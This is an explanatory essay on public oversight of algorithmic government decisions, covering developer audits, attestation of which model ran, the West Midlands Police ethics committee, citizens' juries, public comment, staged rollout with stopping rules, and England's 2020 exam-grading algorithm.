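State legislators have also considered audits of AI developers. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models. A certificate would have given the developer a defence in some lawsuits. If developers can choose their certifier, certifiers have a reason to be lenient, so the power to withdraw a designation matters a lot. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would give the public a way to report misconduct. Illinois's SB 315 also concerns outside audits of AI developers. Legislators often amend such bills heavily, so an agency should read the current text before relying on any of them.

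Even a good audit of a developer covers only part of what a government needs to know. Suppose a language model passes tests for dangerous abilities, and a welfare office then uses it to summarise claimants' files. The developer's auditor will not have seen the office's records, its instructions to the model or how many summaries each caseworker has to read. The model could pass all the tests required of its developer and still leave out claimants' explanations for missing payslips. The office can use the developer's audit as evidence about the model, but it still needs an audit of how it uses the model.

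### Proving which model ran

An audit is also of little use if the agency later runs a different model from the one the auditor examined. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Kemal Bicakci proposes a technical safeguard for agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, relies on remote attestation, in which a computer's processor produces signed evidence of what software it has loaded. It would work roughly like this:

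1. The agency publishes a digital fingerprint of the approved model, scoring criteria and instructions. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code.
2. The model runs in a sealed area of the processor that the computer's operator can't read or alter. The processor calculates the fingerprint of what it has loaded and signs it with a key built into the chip.
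3. The system signs a record that links the application, the model, the criteria and the resulting score.
4. An auditor compares the fingerprints in the record with the published ones.

The auditor can then confirm that the approved model scored the application under the approved criteria, and that nobody changed the score afterwards. She doesn't need to see the model, so an agency can keep it secret if it wants to stop applicants from tailoring their proposals to it. Bicakci recommends that an independent body keep the list of approved fingerprints, because an agency that keeps its own list has a conflict of interest. Cryptographers can also prove, without relying on the chip's manufacturer, that a program ran correctly, but this is still far too slow for large language models.

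Attestation can't prove that the model is accurate, that the criteria are fair or that a person gave the score any thought. If Australia had used it for Robodebt, the department could have proved that its software applied the approved averaging rule correctly to each person, but the debts would still have been unlawful.

An official could also cheat without changing anything. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the official could run an application five times and file only the lowest score, and the record of that run would be valid. Bicakci's design includes a log from which nobody can delete entries unnoticed, but the log would expose the other four runs only if the system had to record every run in it.

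## Review by experts and by the public

An audit can show that an agency ran the model it promised, but someone still has to decide whether the agency should run it at all. That decision depends partly on whether the evidence for the system is sound, which experts in statistics, software or law are best placed to judge. It also depends on whether the people the system will govern want it on the proposed terms, and experts have no special right to answer that for them.

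Expert review and public review are hard to separate. Suppose a police model picks out 100 people as likely to commit serious violence, and 20 of them would. A statistician can estimate that number, but whether 20 is enough depends on whether the police will offer all 100 a youth worker or send officers to their homes, and on how much the other 80 should have to put up with. The public's view depends on the estimate. Someone who supports the model because she has heard that it is right 73 times in 100 might oppose it if she learned that the true number was 20.

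### An ethics committee for the police

West Midlands Police in England and the elected police and crime commissioner who oversees the force have had an ethics committee for data projects since 2019. *Ethical review to support responsible artificial intelligence (AI)*, an academic review based partly on 26 interviews, describes a committee with members from universities, industry, public bodies, charities and policing. Marion Oswald and Claire Paterson-Young, who co-wrote the review, sat on the committee, Oswald as its chair.

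The committee works mainly from documents. A project team describes its purpose, data, methods and legal basis, then answers questions at a meeting. Members vote on whether to advise approving the project with minor or major amendments, rejecting it, or asking for more information. The commissioner and the chief constable make the final decision. The proposals, minutes and advice must be public, and the Foundation for Science and Technology's *The emergence of predictive policing* credits this requirement with drawing national press attention to the force's projects.

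The most controversial was a tool for predicting serious violence. It came from the National Data Analytics Solution, a project that the Home Office funded and West Midlands Police led on behalf of several forces. According to the project's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019), the tool would score everyone already known to the police on their risk of committing a first serious offence with a gun or knife in the next 24 months. The team called it nearly ready for use. The team's presentation to the committee, *NDAS* (2019), reported a "73% precision rate", meaning that 73 of every 100 people flagged in the test went on to commit such an offence.

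There were reasons to doubt this figure, because serious violence is rare. If one in 500 people known to the police will commit a first gun or knife offence within two years, people in a group where 73 in 100 do so are 365 times as likely as average to commit one. Results that good are often due to leakage. The team also seems to have trained the model on data in which one in ten people was an offender. If the 73 per cent came from similar data, the same model would have a precision of only about 20 per cent in a population where one in 100 people offends. A committee member could have exposed this problem by asking how many offenders were in the test data.

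In the National Data Analytics Solution's *Proposed Approach to develop an Ethical Framework* (March 2020), the team also reported a coding error in the definition of the training data. It now said that it could not predict a first offence "with any degree of precision", but gave no corrected figure. *Wired* later reported that precision had fallen below 20 per cent for both the West Midlands and West Yorkshire.

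The team itself had found the error while preparing the tool for use. The committee, which worked from the team's description, had not found it, and neither had an earlier reviewer from the company that helped build the tool.

The ethics committee's review was more useful after the tool for predicting violence failed. According to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2020), one member asked why the team had begun looking for another way to predict violence before working out why this one had failed. The committee asked for more information and advised the team to consider whether police data leave out too much of what leads to violence.

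In July the team returned with a version that picked out the 100 people at highest risk. The team said early results suggested that a narrower version, such as one for people under 25, was more precise than the force's existing method, which is the right comparison to make. But the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *01072020 EC Minutes and Advice* (2020) record that the committee voted unanimously to advise rejecting the tool. The committee still didn't know how the tool would improve decisions, why its accuracy was good enough, or what would protect young people from harmful police action. Several members complained that they had raised the same concerns from the beginning. In November 2021 the National Data Analytics Solution's *2021 11 03 EC Agenda Item 2.1 NDAS VC* (2022) described the tool as paused.

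Of the seven projects the committee advised on that day, it rejected only the violence tool. It asked for more information on three, approved two with major amendments, and approved one with minor amendments.

#### A number that two sides read differently

The project that received the least criticism was a tool for finding signs of modern slavery in police records. Its team had told the committee that the tool's recall, or sensitivity, was 60.6 per cent. When a member worried that it would overlook many cases, the team replied that it missed 17.02 per cent, but a recall of 60.6 per cent means that it missed 39.4 per cent.

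The two numbers are compatible if 17.02 per cent is a share of all the records in the test, including those that did not involve slavery. In that case, about 432 of every 1,000 records would have involved slavery, and the tool would have found 262 and missed 170. The member was therefore right to worry. The committee asked the team to report in future how many people the tool would identify, how many of those it would identify wrongly and how many people it would miss.

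Members also wanted a guarantee that the tool's output would not reach the immigration authorities. The police refused, arguing that a theoretical risk to some victims was no reason to leave others unidentified. Better statistics can't settle this disagreement. The risk matters most to victims who are in the country illegally, and a committee of experts has no obvious right to accept or refuse it for them.

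#### What the advice changed later

The committee is now called the West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel. According to its annual report for 2024/25, members raised concerns about a chatbot that answers non-emergency calls. The force then began telling callers that they were not talking to a person, and it redesigned the system so that callers could reach one. The panel also sent back an algorithm for predicting serious harm in stalking cases, because it might wrongly flag too many cases and miss too many others. This is the panel's own account, but the changes are specific enough for an outsider to check.

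The panel's independence is less clear. Jonathan Jardine, chief executive of the commissioner's office, became a member that year. He can probably get the panel's advice to the right people, but he works for one of the officials it advises. The police force's attention to the panel has also varied. In the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 27.03.2024* (2024), the chair asks whether a senior police representative will come to future meetings.

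### Green's two stages

An advisory committee can't stop a system if the people it advises want to go ahead. Green, who doubts that officials can reliably catch a system's mistakes once it is running, would give the public that power before the system starts. His proposal for high-stakes decisions has two stages:

1. The agency justifies the system in writing. It explains why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and provides evidence that the algorithm improves decisions and that any human oversight works. If the system violates fundamental rights, suits the decision badly or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with oversight.
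2. The agency publishes the justification, and may not use the system until the public has reviewed and approved it.

The second stage goes well beyond Canada's peer review, which leaves the decision with the department. The order of the stages also makes sense, since people can judge a proposal better once they have the evidence.

But public approval is only as reliable as that evidence. If the police had published a justification for the violence tool in late 2019, it would have included the 73 per cent figure, and residents might have approved the tool because of it. An independent reviewer therefore needs to check the first stage before the second begins, and the approval should lapse if an important figure turns out to be wrong.

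Green's second stage also needs an institution that can approve or reject a proposal on the public's behalf. Governments have tried several ways of involving the public in decisions about technology. Only one of the three described here includes a vote that binds the agency.

| | Who takes part | What the agency must do |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance ordinance | Residents comment and an elected council votes | Get the council's approval before it buys or uses the technology |
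| Citizens' jury | A small group studies the question for several days | Usually nothing |
| Public comment | Anyone who writes in | For American federal rules, respond to the important points |

### A vote before the purchase

Seattle in 2017 and Oakland in 2018 passed ordinances that require city council approval for surveillance technology. In Oakland, a department that wants the technology first writes an impact report and a policy for using it. The Privacy Advisory Commission, which is made up of residents, discusses both documents in public and makes a recommendation. The council then has to decide whether the benefits outweigh the costs and any harm to civil liberties. If the council approves, the department reports back every year.

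Under a similar rule for welfare algorithms, Amsterdam's council would have voted on Smart Check before the city bought or built it, instead of hearing about it after years of work.

With the commission's support, Oakland's council banned the city's use of facial recognition in 2019 and predictive policing in early 2021. It is hard to know how much the ordinance contributed to these bans. San Francisco banned facial recognition a few months before Oakland did, and cities whose residents distrust surveillance are more likely to pass ordinances like Oakland's. Still, the commission gave people who objected a regular place to do so, and departments had to answer them with documents.

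Seattle's experience shows that a surveillance law can miss the algorithm inside a device. *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability* (2019), a study of the city's ordinance by Meg Young, Michael Katell and Peaks Krafft, found notable cases in which city employees did not recognise that a technology they were describing relied on algorithms or machine learning. A licence plate reader, for example, is a camera with a program that turns images into text, and the program can misread a plate. A council that thinks it is approving a camera won't ask how often that happens. A surveillance law might also not cover a model that scores welfare applications, because such a model might not count as surveillance.

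The other weakness is that a council can approve a system even when its advisers object. In 2024 Seattle's council approved police street cameras and a centre for monitoring them, despite objections from the community working group that the ordinance had set up to advise it. This isn't necessarily a failure, because voters elected the council and not the working group, and they can remove council members who ignore advice they agree with. An ordinance guarantees that elected people make the decision in public. Many of its supporters hope for more than that, though most agencies don't offer even this much.

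### Citizens' juries on accuracy and explanation

A citizens' jury gives ordinary people several days to consider a technology, whereas councillors usually have a few hours. The Jefferson Center's *Citizens Juries Artificial Intelligence* describes two juries on AI that Britain's data protection regulator and a patient safety research centre held in February and March 2019, one in Coventry and one in Manchester. Each jury had 18 members and lasted five days. The organisers recruited people through radio, newspaper and job advertisements, and chose a cross-section of the public. Repeating the jury with different people helps to show whether the result depends on who takes part.

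The jurors heard from experts and then chose between three AI systems. The first explained its decisions fully but was less accurate than a human expert. The second was about as accurate as an expert and gave a partial explanation. The third was more accurate than an expert but gave no explanation. The jurors made this choice for four uses: diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to patients, selecting job applicants, and deciding which offenders should go on a rehabilitation programme.

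They generally preferred accuracy for the two medical uses, but for jobs and criminal justice they valued explanation at least as much. They reasoned, sensibly, that a stroke patient mostly wants the right treatment quickly, while a rejected job applicant needs to know the reason in order to challenge it or do better next time.

This is fairly good evidence against the objection that the public lacks the knowledge to take part. The jurors didn't need to understand how a neural network works to see that an explanation matters more in some situations than in others. Pop Stefanija and Heyman's *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, a study of juries on AI ethics, likewise describes such juries as a way for non-experts to weigh conflicting values instead of having someone above them write the rules. But these jurors had five days and expert help. An online survey of people who have thought about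 the question for two minutes would be much weaker evidence of what the public wants. The jurors were also just 36 people who answered advertisements, so their views can't show what percentage of the country agrees with them.

The juries' answers also depended on the question they were given, which assumed that requiring an explanation reduces accuracy. Often it reduces accuracy very little. In the German study of jobseekers, for example, a decision tree that fits on one page did nearly as well as a complex model. *AI in Business and Society*, a later paper on the same juries, calls the trade-off "perceived" and revisits the official finding that jurors clearly preferred accuracy in some settings. A vendor could quote that finding to defend a secret model when a readable one would work just as well, so an expert should check that a trade-off exists before a jury discusses it.

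The juries had some influence. ICO's *Project explain* (2019) reported on them and outlined the guidance the regulator planned to write with the Alan Turing Institute. The final guidance, published in 2020, tells organisations to fit their explanations to the situation, much as the jurors had done. The team behind the violence tool listed a draft of the guidance among the sources for its own ethical framework. But guidance isn't law, and no agency had to drop a system because of the views of the 36 jurors in Coventry and Manchester.

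### Public comment

Inviting written comments from anyone costs less than holding a jury and lets more people take part. When an American federal agency wants to make a rule, it generally has to publish a draft, accept comments and respond to the significant ones. A court can strike down the rule if the agency ignores an important objection.

Public comments can change a proposed rule. In 2019 the American housing department proposed giving landlords, lenders and insurers special defences against claims that their algorithms discriminated. The proposal received more than 45,000 comments, many of them hostile. In the final rule of 2020, the department dropped the defences specific to algorithms but kept other changes that civil rights groups opposed.

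The number of comments means little. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had used a program to submit more than 7 million of them. A language model could now make each fake comment different and so harder to detect. An agency therefore shouldn't treat comments as votes. One comment from a welfare lawyer pointing out that income averaging can't prove a debt is more useful than many comments that only express a dislike of computers.

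An agency often buys software without making a rule, so the duty to invite public comments never arises. Comments also tend to come from organisations with staff to write them, and people waiting for a benefit payment are unlikely to read government notices.

### When officials don't have to listen

Officials can also consult people and then do largely what they had already planned, as Amsterdam did after its participation council objected to Smart Check. West Midlands members thought something similar was happening when the violence tool kept coming back to them.

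When an agency rejects advice, a written reply makes it easier to tell whether the agency considered it, and lets readers judge the reasons. The police in the West Midlands had to give their reasons in writing, and they answered the committee's comments one by one in a public table. They refused a request for outside legal advice because they knew of no precedent for it. They also refused to consult two specialist committees of the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, saying they would need to know the specific benefits before spending taxpayers' money. The second reason is fairly good, but the first is poor because a lack of precedent doesn't make outside advice less useful.

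A written reply still leaves the decision with the agency. For systems that can take away someone's liberty or income, a binding vote by elected officials seems better, with an advisory panel to suggest questions. For software that finds duplicate records, a panel's advice is probably enough.

### The dispute over legitimacy

Some philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether any process could give a machine rightful authority over people. John Danaher, an Irish philosopher of law, argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that algocracy is a real danger. He uses the term for a system in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions.

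Danaher starts from an older argument about rule by experts. The philosopher David Estlund argued that knowing which political decisions are better does not entitle a small group to rule, because other people could reasonably refuse to accept the group's claim to know better, even if the claim were true. Danaher thinks that algorithms raise the same problem in a more severe form. Their methods may be so complicated that nobody affected by a decision can follow the reasoning behind it, and people can't properly take part in a process they can't understand. He considers several remedies, such as having humans review the results, but doubts that they will be enough.

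Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, then both at the University of Pennsylvania, are more favourable, arguing in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that American agencies can use machine learning responsibly within existing law. In their view, officials still choose the algorithm's goal, so they give up no more power than when they rely on a measuring instrument. American courts decide whether a procedure is fair by weighing what the person could lose, how likely a mistake is and how much extra safeguards would reduce that likelihood, and what those safeguards would cost the government. An algorithm would do well on this test if it made fewer mistakes than officials do. An agency must also give reasons, but Coglianese and Lehr think it can usually do so by explaining the algorithm's purpose, data and test results, without tracing every calculation.

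The two sides partly address different questions. Coglianese and Lehr show that a court could uphold such a system, while Danaher asks whether the people subject to it have good reason to accept its authority. The defence also depends on accurate test results, and those for the violence tool were badly wrong.

Danaher's argument has a gap too. Most people can't follow a tax code either, but they accept it partly because opposition politicians, lawyers and journalists can read it and will complain if something is wrong. An algorithm could have authority in the same way if independent people can examine it and someone can replace it. That is possible for a model as simple as Amsterdam's, but much harder for a large neural network that even its developers can't fully explain, so Danaher's worry remains strong there.

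Cavaliere and Romeo (2022), in *From Poisons to Antidotes*, go further than Coglianese and Lehr and argue that algorithms could strengthen democracy. They distinguish two sources of legitimacy. A government has input legitimacy if its decisions reflect what people want, and output legitimacy if its decisions serve people's welfare and protect their rights. They think populist politicians put far too much weight on input legitimacy. They argue that algorithms could improve output legitimacy, partly because policymakers would no longer need to satisfy voters' "often irrational and detrimental concerns".

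Cavaliere and Romeo attach three conditions. People must understand the issues that the government automates, control which issues go to the machine, and be able to evaluate and challenge the results. These are good conditions, but they seem hard to reconcile with the argument. If voters are too irrational to influence a policy, it isn't clear why they can be trusted to choose which policies a machine should make, and if they can be trusted with that, there is less reason to keep them from influencing the policies themselves. Cavaliere and Romeo also cite research in which civil liberties declined and corruption rose under populist governments. This is evidence against populists, but it doesn't show that algorithms would do better, and a populist government could also choose the algorithm's goal.

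### Majorities and the people affected

Cavaliere and Romeo are right that a majority can approve something that harms a minority. This is a particular risk with welfare, because most voters don't receive the benefits. The Max Planck Society describes three surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain that measured how much the views of recipients and non-recipients differ.

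Participants imagined applying for benefits. They could choose to wait longer, for example eight weeks, for a decision by a human official, or to get a faster decision by AI with a 5 to 30 per cent higher risk of wrongful rejection. If officials wrongly rejected 10 of every 100 people who qualified, a 30 per cent higher risk would mean that AI wrongly rejected 13. About 20 per cent of the American sample received benefits, in line with the population. In Britain, the researchers recruited equal numbers of people who did and did not receive Universal Credit, a benefit for households with low incomes, to compare the groups more reliably.

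Many people were willing to accept slightly more mistakes for a faster answer, but recipients were clearly less willing than others. In Britain, many participants preferred a human official even when the AI was just as fast and accurate. This suggests that better test results alone won't persuade everyone.

The researchers also asked members of each group to predict what the other group would choose. People who didn't receive benefits overestimated how much recipients would trust the AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate predictions. Recipients understood the other group better. A council with no benefit recipients on it could therefore believe that recipients support a system when most of them don't.

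The choices were hypothetical, and people who have lived with a system for a year might view it more or less favourably. But the surveys show how an average can mislead. Suppose 60 per cent of people without benefits support a system and 35 per cent of recipients do. If recipients are a fifth of the population, a representative survey will show 55 per cent support, although almost two thirds of the people the system will decide about do not support it.

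Reporting the two groups separately would fix this with almost no extra work. Deciding how much extra weight to give the affected group is harder. A veto would protect recipients from a careless majority, but it could also let them block any check on their own applications, in which taxpayers have a fair interest.

Under Green's proposal, an agency may not use a system that violates fundamental rights, even if the public approves of it. Courts can enforce this rule in countries where citizens can sue, as the Dutch court did with SyRI, even though an elected parliament had passed the law behind it. But many burdens, such as a needless home visit or a month's delay in payment, don't violate fundamental rights. For these, a council could ask a jury of recipients to examine the proposal and publish its answer. Before voting, the council could then explain in writing why it accepts or rejects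 that answer.

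## From pilot to full scale

When a council votes on a system that has been piloted, the evidence usually comes from a few offices over a few months. A good result is a reason to expand the system, but how far depends on how many cases the pilot covered and how closely cases in the rest of the country resemble them.

### What a clean pilot can rule out

Suppose a benefits agency lets software decide 1,000 applications and finds no serious failure, such as refusing someone who has no other income and is entitled to help. The true failure rate could still be well above zero, because rare failures may not have come up yet. If the software fails in a share p of cases and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. The 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate after n cases without a failure is therefore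 about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

For 1,000 cases the limit is 0.3 per cent, so a pilot without a serious failure is compatible with about 3,000 serious failures in a million decisions. The real number may be much lower, but the agency can't establish that from this pilot. To bring the limit down to 10 in a million, it would need 300,000 cases without a serious failure.

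These limits are too low if the agency doesn't notice every failure. If it notices only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. The limits are also too low if the cases aren't independent. If the 1,000 applicants work for 50 employers, and the software reads each employer's payslips either always correctly or always wrongly, the pilot has in effect tested about 50 cases, and the limit is closer to 6 per cent.

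### What changes with scale

The rule of three applies only to people like those in the pilot. Suppose the software fails once in 1,000 applications from people with steady jobs and 20 times in 1,000 from seasonal workers. If seasonal workers are 1 per cent of applicants in the pilot city and 15 per cent nationally, the failure rate rises from about 1,200 to 3,850 per million applications, although the software hasn't changed.

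People also change their behaviour. Few applicants learn how a pilot works, but once a system decides every claim in the country, advice websites will explain which answers it favours. The records change too, because they depend on where officials look, which the model now influences. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, notes that predictions based on biased records can amplify the bias. Most offices still produce records that the model hasn't influenced during a pilot, but not after national adoption.

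Errors also spread further. A program that misreads a type of payslip does so in every office, whereas a clerk who misreads a payslip harms one family. If the housing and tax offices copy the wrong income figure, the same family may lose its rent support and receive a tax demand. An official who checks the figure against those offices' files won't find the error, because they contain the same figure.

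Finally, returning to manual decisions becomes harder. Suppose an agency has 100 caseworkers who handle 2,000 applications a week, and it keeps only 30 caseworkers after adoption. If it then has to switch the software off, those 30 can handle 600 applications a week, and the backlog grows by 1,400 every week. The agency also loses its baseline, because caseworkers no longer decide enough ordinary applications for anyone to measure their performance on them.

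### England's exam grades in 2020

England adopted a grading algorithm everywhere at once in 2020, after the government cancelled that summer's exams because of Covid-19. Universities choose students largely by their A levels, exams that most students take at 18. Grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail. A minister directed the exams regulator, Ofqual, to keep overall results similar to those of earlier years as far as possible.

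Ofqual asked teachers for two things: the grade each student would probably have got, and a ranking of the students in each subject. The teachers' grades were generous. They would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7 per cent in 2019 to 13.9 per cent. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the method it used instead, which went roughly like this:

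1. Take the grades that the school's students got in the subject over the previous three years.
2. Adjust them if this year's students did better or worse than those students in their exams at 16.
3. Give out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

In one of Ofqual's examples, 89 students at a school took a subject over three years, and 4 of them failed. If the school had a similar class of 30 in 2020, the method would fail about one student, the lowest-ranked, even if the teachers expected everyone to pass. For very small classes, where past results are a poor guide, Ofqual relied on the teachers' grades.

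#### What the test showed

Ofqual claimed that it had chosen the most accurate method it tested and had found no evidence of bias against particular groups of students. It tested 11 variants by using each to predict the 2019 grades from earlier years' data. This was a sensible design, and the results were available before any student received a grade. The table gives the results for four subjects, and its last column is derived from the others.

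| Subject | Students | Exact grade right | Right within one grade | Wrong by two grades or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 47,044 | 68% | 98.6% | About 700 |
| Biology | 63,580 | 65% | 98.1% | About 1,200 |
| Maths | 83,898 | 61% | 96.1% | About 3,300 |
| Drama | 8,970 | 52% | 94.8% | About 500 |

In biology alone, about 22,000 students would have received a different grade from the one they earned. Ofqual pointed out that ordinary marking is also imprecise, and that examiners agree with the senior examiner's grade about as often as the method got the grade right. That comparison of error rates is fair, but a marker's mistake concerns work the student did, and someone can mark that work again. A student whose grade was based on her school's history had no exam paper to re-mark.

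The test also had a serious flaw. Teachers hadn't ranked their students in 2019, so Ofqual ranked them by their actual exam marks. This is a form of leakage, because the ranking came from the results the method was supposed to predict. In 2020 the rankings came from teachers, who make mistakes. If a teacher reversed two students on either side of the line between a B and a C, both got the wrong grade. Ofqual acknowledged that its accuracy figures assumed correct rankings. It could have estimated the effect of ranking errors with little extra work by randomly swapping some neighbouring students and rerunning the test.

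Ofqual's checks for bias compared groups such as boys and girls, or richer and poorer students, and were less suited to showing the effect of class size. In Latin, where 72 per cent of schools had very small classes, the share of students with an A or better was almost 20 percentage points above the statistical prediction. In maths, where 9 per cent of schools had very small classes, it was 0.4 points above. A student's chance of keeping a generous grade therefore depended partly on class size.

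#### The offer of outside experts

The Royal Statistical Society, the professional body for British statisticians, wrote to Ofqual in April, according to Civil Service World's *A-Level algorithm row*. It thought Ofqual's technical advisory group had too few independent members and offered two of its Fellows. The Royal Statistical Society (2020) says it pointed out from the start that rankings were uncertain, especially for students in the middle of a class. Ofqual's test left out this problem.

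Ofqual would consider the two Fellows only if they signed a confidentiality agreement. The Society understood the agreement to bar them from commenting on the choice of model for years, and the Fellows never joined. In a public reply, Ofqual (2020) said this reading was incorrect, because members could comment on anything once it was published and the agreement protected only confidential information, so that people could speak freely. Ashby and Witherspoon (2020), the Society's president and one of its vice-presidents, answered that much of what mattered might never be published, such as who had set the limit on grade inflation and how, and that the Fellows could not have discussed it for five years. They also said that Ofqual had taken 51 days to answer their questions, and then only in general terms.

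The two descriptions of the agreement are largely compatible. Confidentiality was reasonable while the group was working, but a five-year ban on explaining the trade-offs would have stopped independent members from doing much of what makes them useful to the public. An agreement that expired on results day, except where it covered data about schools and students, would have met most of both sides' concerns. Nobody can know whether two more statisticians would have changed the outcome, since they couldn't have overruled the minister's direction on grades.

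#### Results and withdrawal

The results came out on 13 August. Of 718,276 A-level grades, 39.1 per cent, or about 281,000, were lower than the teachers' grades, and some 25,000 were lower by at least two grades. Ofqual reported in its summary that 96.4 per cent of grades were the same as the teacher's or within one grade of it. Both figures are correct, but a student can lose a university place over a single grade. Teachers had graded generously, so a lower grade wasn't necessarily wrong, and overall results still rose slightly. But students had no exam results they could use to show that their grades were mistakes.

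After protests, the government and Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades within days. Students received their teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher, according to FE News' *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). This was possible only because schools had already submitted a grade for every student, which gave England an unplanned fallback. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* found that the teachers' grades were on average about half a grade higher than those of earlier years, but introduced no substantial new bias.

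Officials had some chance to stop earlier. In a debate recorded in Hansard's *Education* (2020), the opposition peer Lord Watson said that Cambridge Assessment, which runs an exam board, had warned ministers and Ofqual of serious flaws two weeks before results day. This is a political opponent's account. Officials can act on such a warning more easily if they have agreed beforehand what would make them stop.

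### Expanding in stages

England needed grades for everyone by August, so it couldn't have started with a tenth of its schools. Most agencies have more time. For the benefits software, an agency with 40 offices might fix a plan like this before it begins:

| Stage | Where the software decides | Condition for going on | Condition for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Nowhere | Fewer wrong decisions than caseworkers | As many wrong decisions, or more |
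| Pilot | One office, for 1,000 applications | At most two serious failures | A third serious failure |
| Expansion | 10 offices, which a lottery picks | Fewer wrong decisions than in the other 30 after six months | More serious failures than in the other 30 |
| Wide use | 36 offices | A yearly review against the last four | Parliament does not renew the law |

The last column contains the stopping rules, the conditions under which the trial must end or the agency must withdraw the system. Suppose the pilot stops at the third serious failure. If the software's true rate of serious failure is 1 in 1,000, which the agency might accept, the pilot has about an 8 per cent chance of stopping needlessly. If the true rate is 5 in 1,000, which is too high, it has about a 12 per cent chance of not stopping. Stopping at the second failure would catch more bad systems but also reject more good ones.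 The agency has to choose this number in advance, because after the third failure the project team will probably find a reason not to count one of them. Amsterdam had no such number for its pilot, and its officials had to decide what an inconclusive result meant.

The lottery in the third stage makes the expansion a randomised trial. If offices volunteered instead, the first ten would probably have the keenest staff and the tidiest records. The agency can add more offices in random batches, using those still waiting as the comparison group. Permanently keeping four offices off the software preserves a baseline and some caseworkers who can still decide cases without it. Applicants in those offices may get worse decisions if the software is better, so the agency could rotate which offices go without it.

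The plan should name one person to apply the stopping rules. That person should see the results directly, be able to halt the system the same day without asking the minister, and not be judged on whether the system is adopted. In the UAE, a minister would be a poor choice because the government wants half its services on agentic AI within two years and judges performance partly by speed.

To halt the software, an agency also needs a way to process applications without it. It can test this by switching the software off in one office for a week every few months and measuring how long applicants wait. If a serious backlog builds up within the week, the agency's promise to stop isn't credible, because it has cut too many caseworkers.

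A sunset clause ends the legal authority for a system on a fixed date unless parliament renews it, so the proposer has to make the case again, using evidence from real use. Without such a clause, critics have to persuade parliament to repeal a law, and a system can continue simply because nobody acts. However, renewal can become a formality. The US Congress put sunset clauses on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. A law could require an independent audit before each renewal vote, but if the agency can no longer work without the software, parliament will have little choice but to renew.

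### Whether the institution is ready

Software can pass every planned test and still fail because nobody is available to act on its output. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two AI projects in a large public school system that worked technically but stalled before wide use. All three authors work at the Philippine education department's AI research centre.

One project estimates children's body measurements from photographs to find children who may need help. The team collected its first data and built an early model within two months. Getting data from more schools took over six more months because the team had to negotiate approval and access at multiple sites. The other project looks for signs of learning difficulties in recordings of children reading aloud. Before any wider use, internal reviewers required limits on who could see a child's risk score,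 a comparison with existing screening, safeguards against stigmatising labels, and a formal route for referring children to qualified staff.

From these cases, Legara and her co-authors derive five things to check before a pilot and again at every later stage:

- Approvals and daily work: someone has the authority to say no, and the system fits what staff already do.
- Data: the institution can lawfully get records that represent everyone the system will cover.
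- Oversight: qualified people can review the output, overrule it and help the person concerned.
- Money: there is a budget for maintenance and retraining after the pilot.
- Law: the institution has settled consent, data sharing and appeals.

They don't add these up into a score. An unresolved legal question about sharing data may block a project, while a shortage of trained staff may only limit it to a pilot. They want the assessment done before the pilot because once the institution has committed money, "reversal becomes politically difficult".

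The framework is useful as a checklist, but the evidence for it is thin. Two cases from one school system, described by people who work in that field, can't show that institutions that pass all five checks do better. Legara and colleagues acknowledge that independent teams need to try the framework in other countries and sectors. A ministry could also use "not ready" as a permanent excuse, so each gap should have a deadline and someone responsible for closing it.

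### When waiting does harm

Critics of delay can point out that the existing system keeps harming people during all these stages. An agency can account for this by comparing the expected harm of each option, which is the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added together.

Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 3,000 people a year. After a good shadow run, the agency thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the software would wrongly refuse 2,000, and a 30 per cent chance that some problem of scale would push the number to 6,000. Over five years, the options look like this:

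| Option | Expected wrongful refusals |
|---|---|
| Keep the caseworkers | 15,000 |
| Adopt everywhere, with no way back | 16,000 |
| Adopt everywhere, and go back after a year if the software is worse | 12,400 |
| Use it in a tenth of offices for a year, then choose the better method everywhere | 12,220 |

Never adopting the software is nearly as bad as adopting it irreversibly. The two options that let the agency learn and change its mind are much better, and about equally good. But the third option's total assumes that the agency can reverse the adoption immediately and recognise a worse result without a comparison group. If reversing it takes an extra year, that total rises to 13,300.

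The critics of delay are right when the earlier evidence is strong. If the agency were 95 per cent sure that the software was better, and could still go back quickly, a year-long trial in a tenth of offices would lead to about 720 more wrongful refusals than adopting everywhere at once. In this example, adopting everywhere at once is the better choice if the agency is more than 75 per cent sure. Because the choice depends on how sure the agency is, the proposer shouldn't supply that percentage. It should come from the shadow run and from how often similar systems that tested well went on to work well in use.

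The table also gives equal weight to every wrongful refusal. If each of the software's mistakes takes longer to correct and therefore does one and a half times as much harm as a caseworker's, then 2,000 wrongful refusals by the software are as bad as 3,000 by caseworkers, and the agency would gain nothing from adopting it. A faster appeal process might then help applicants more than a better model.
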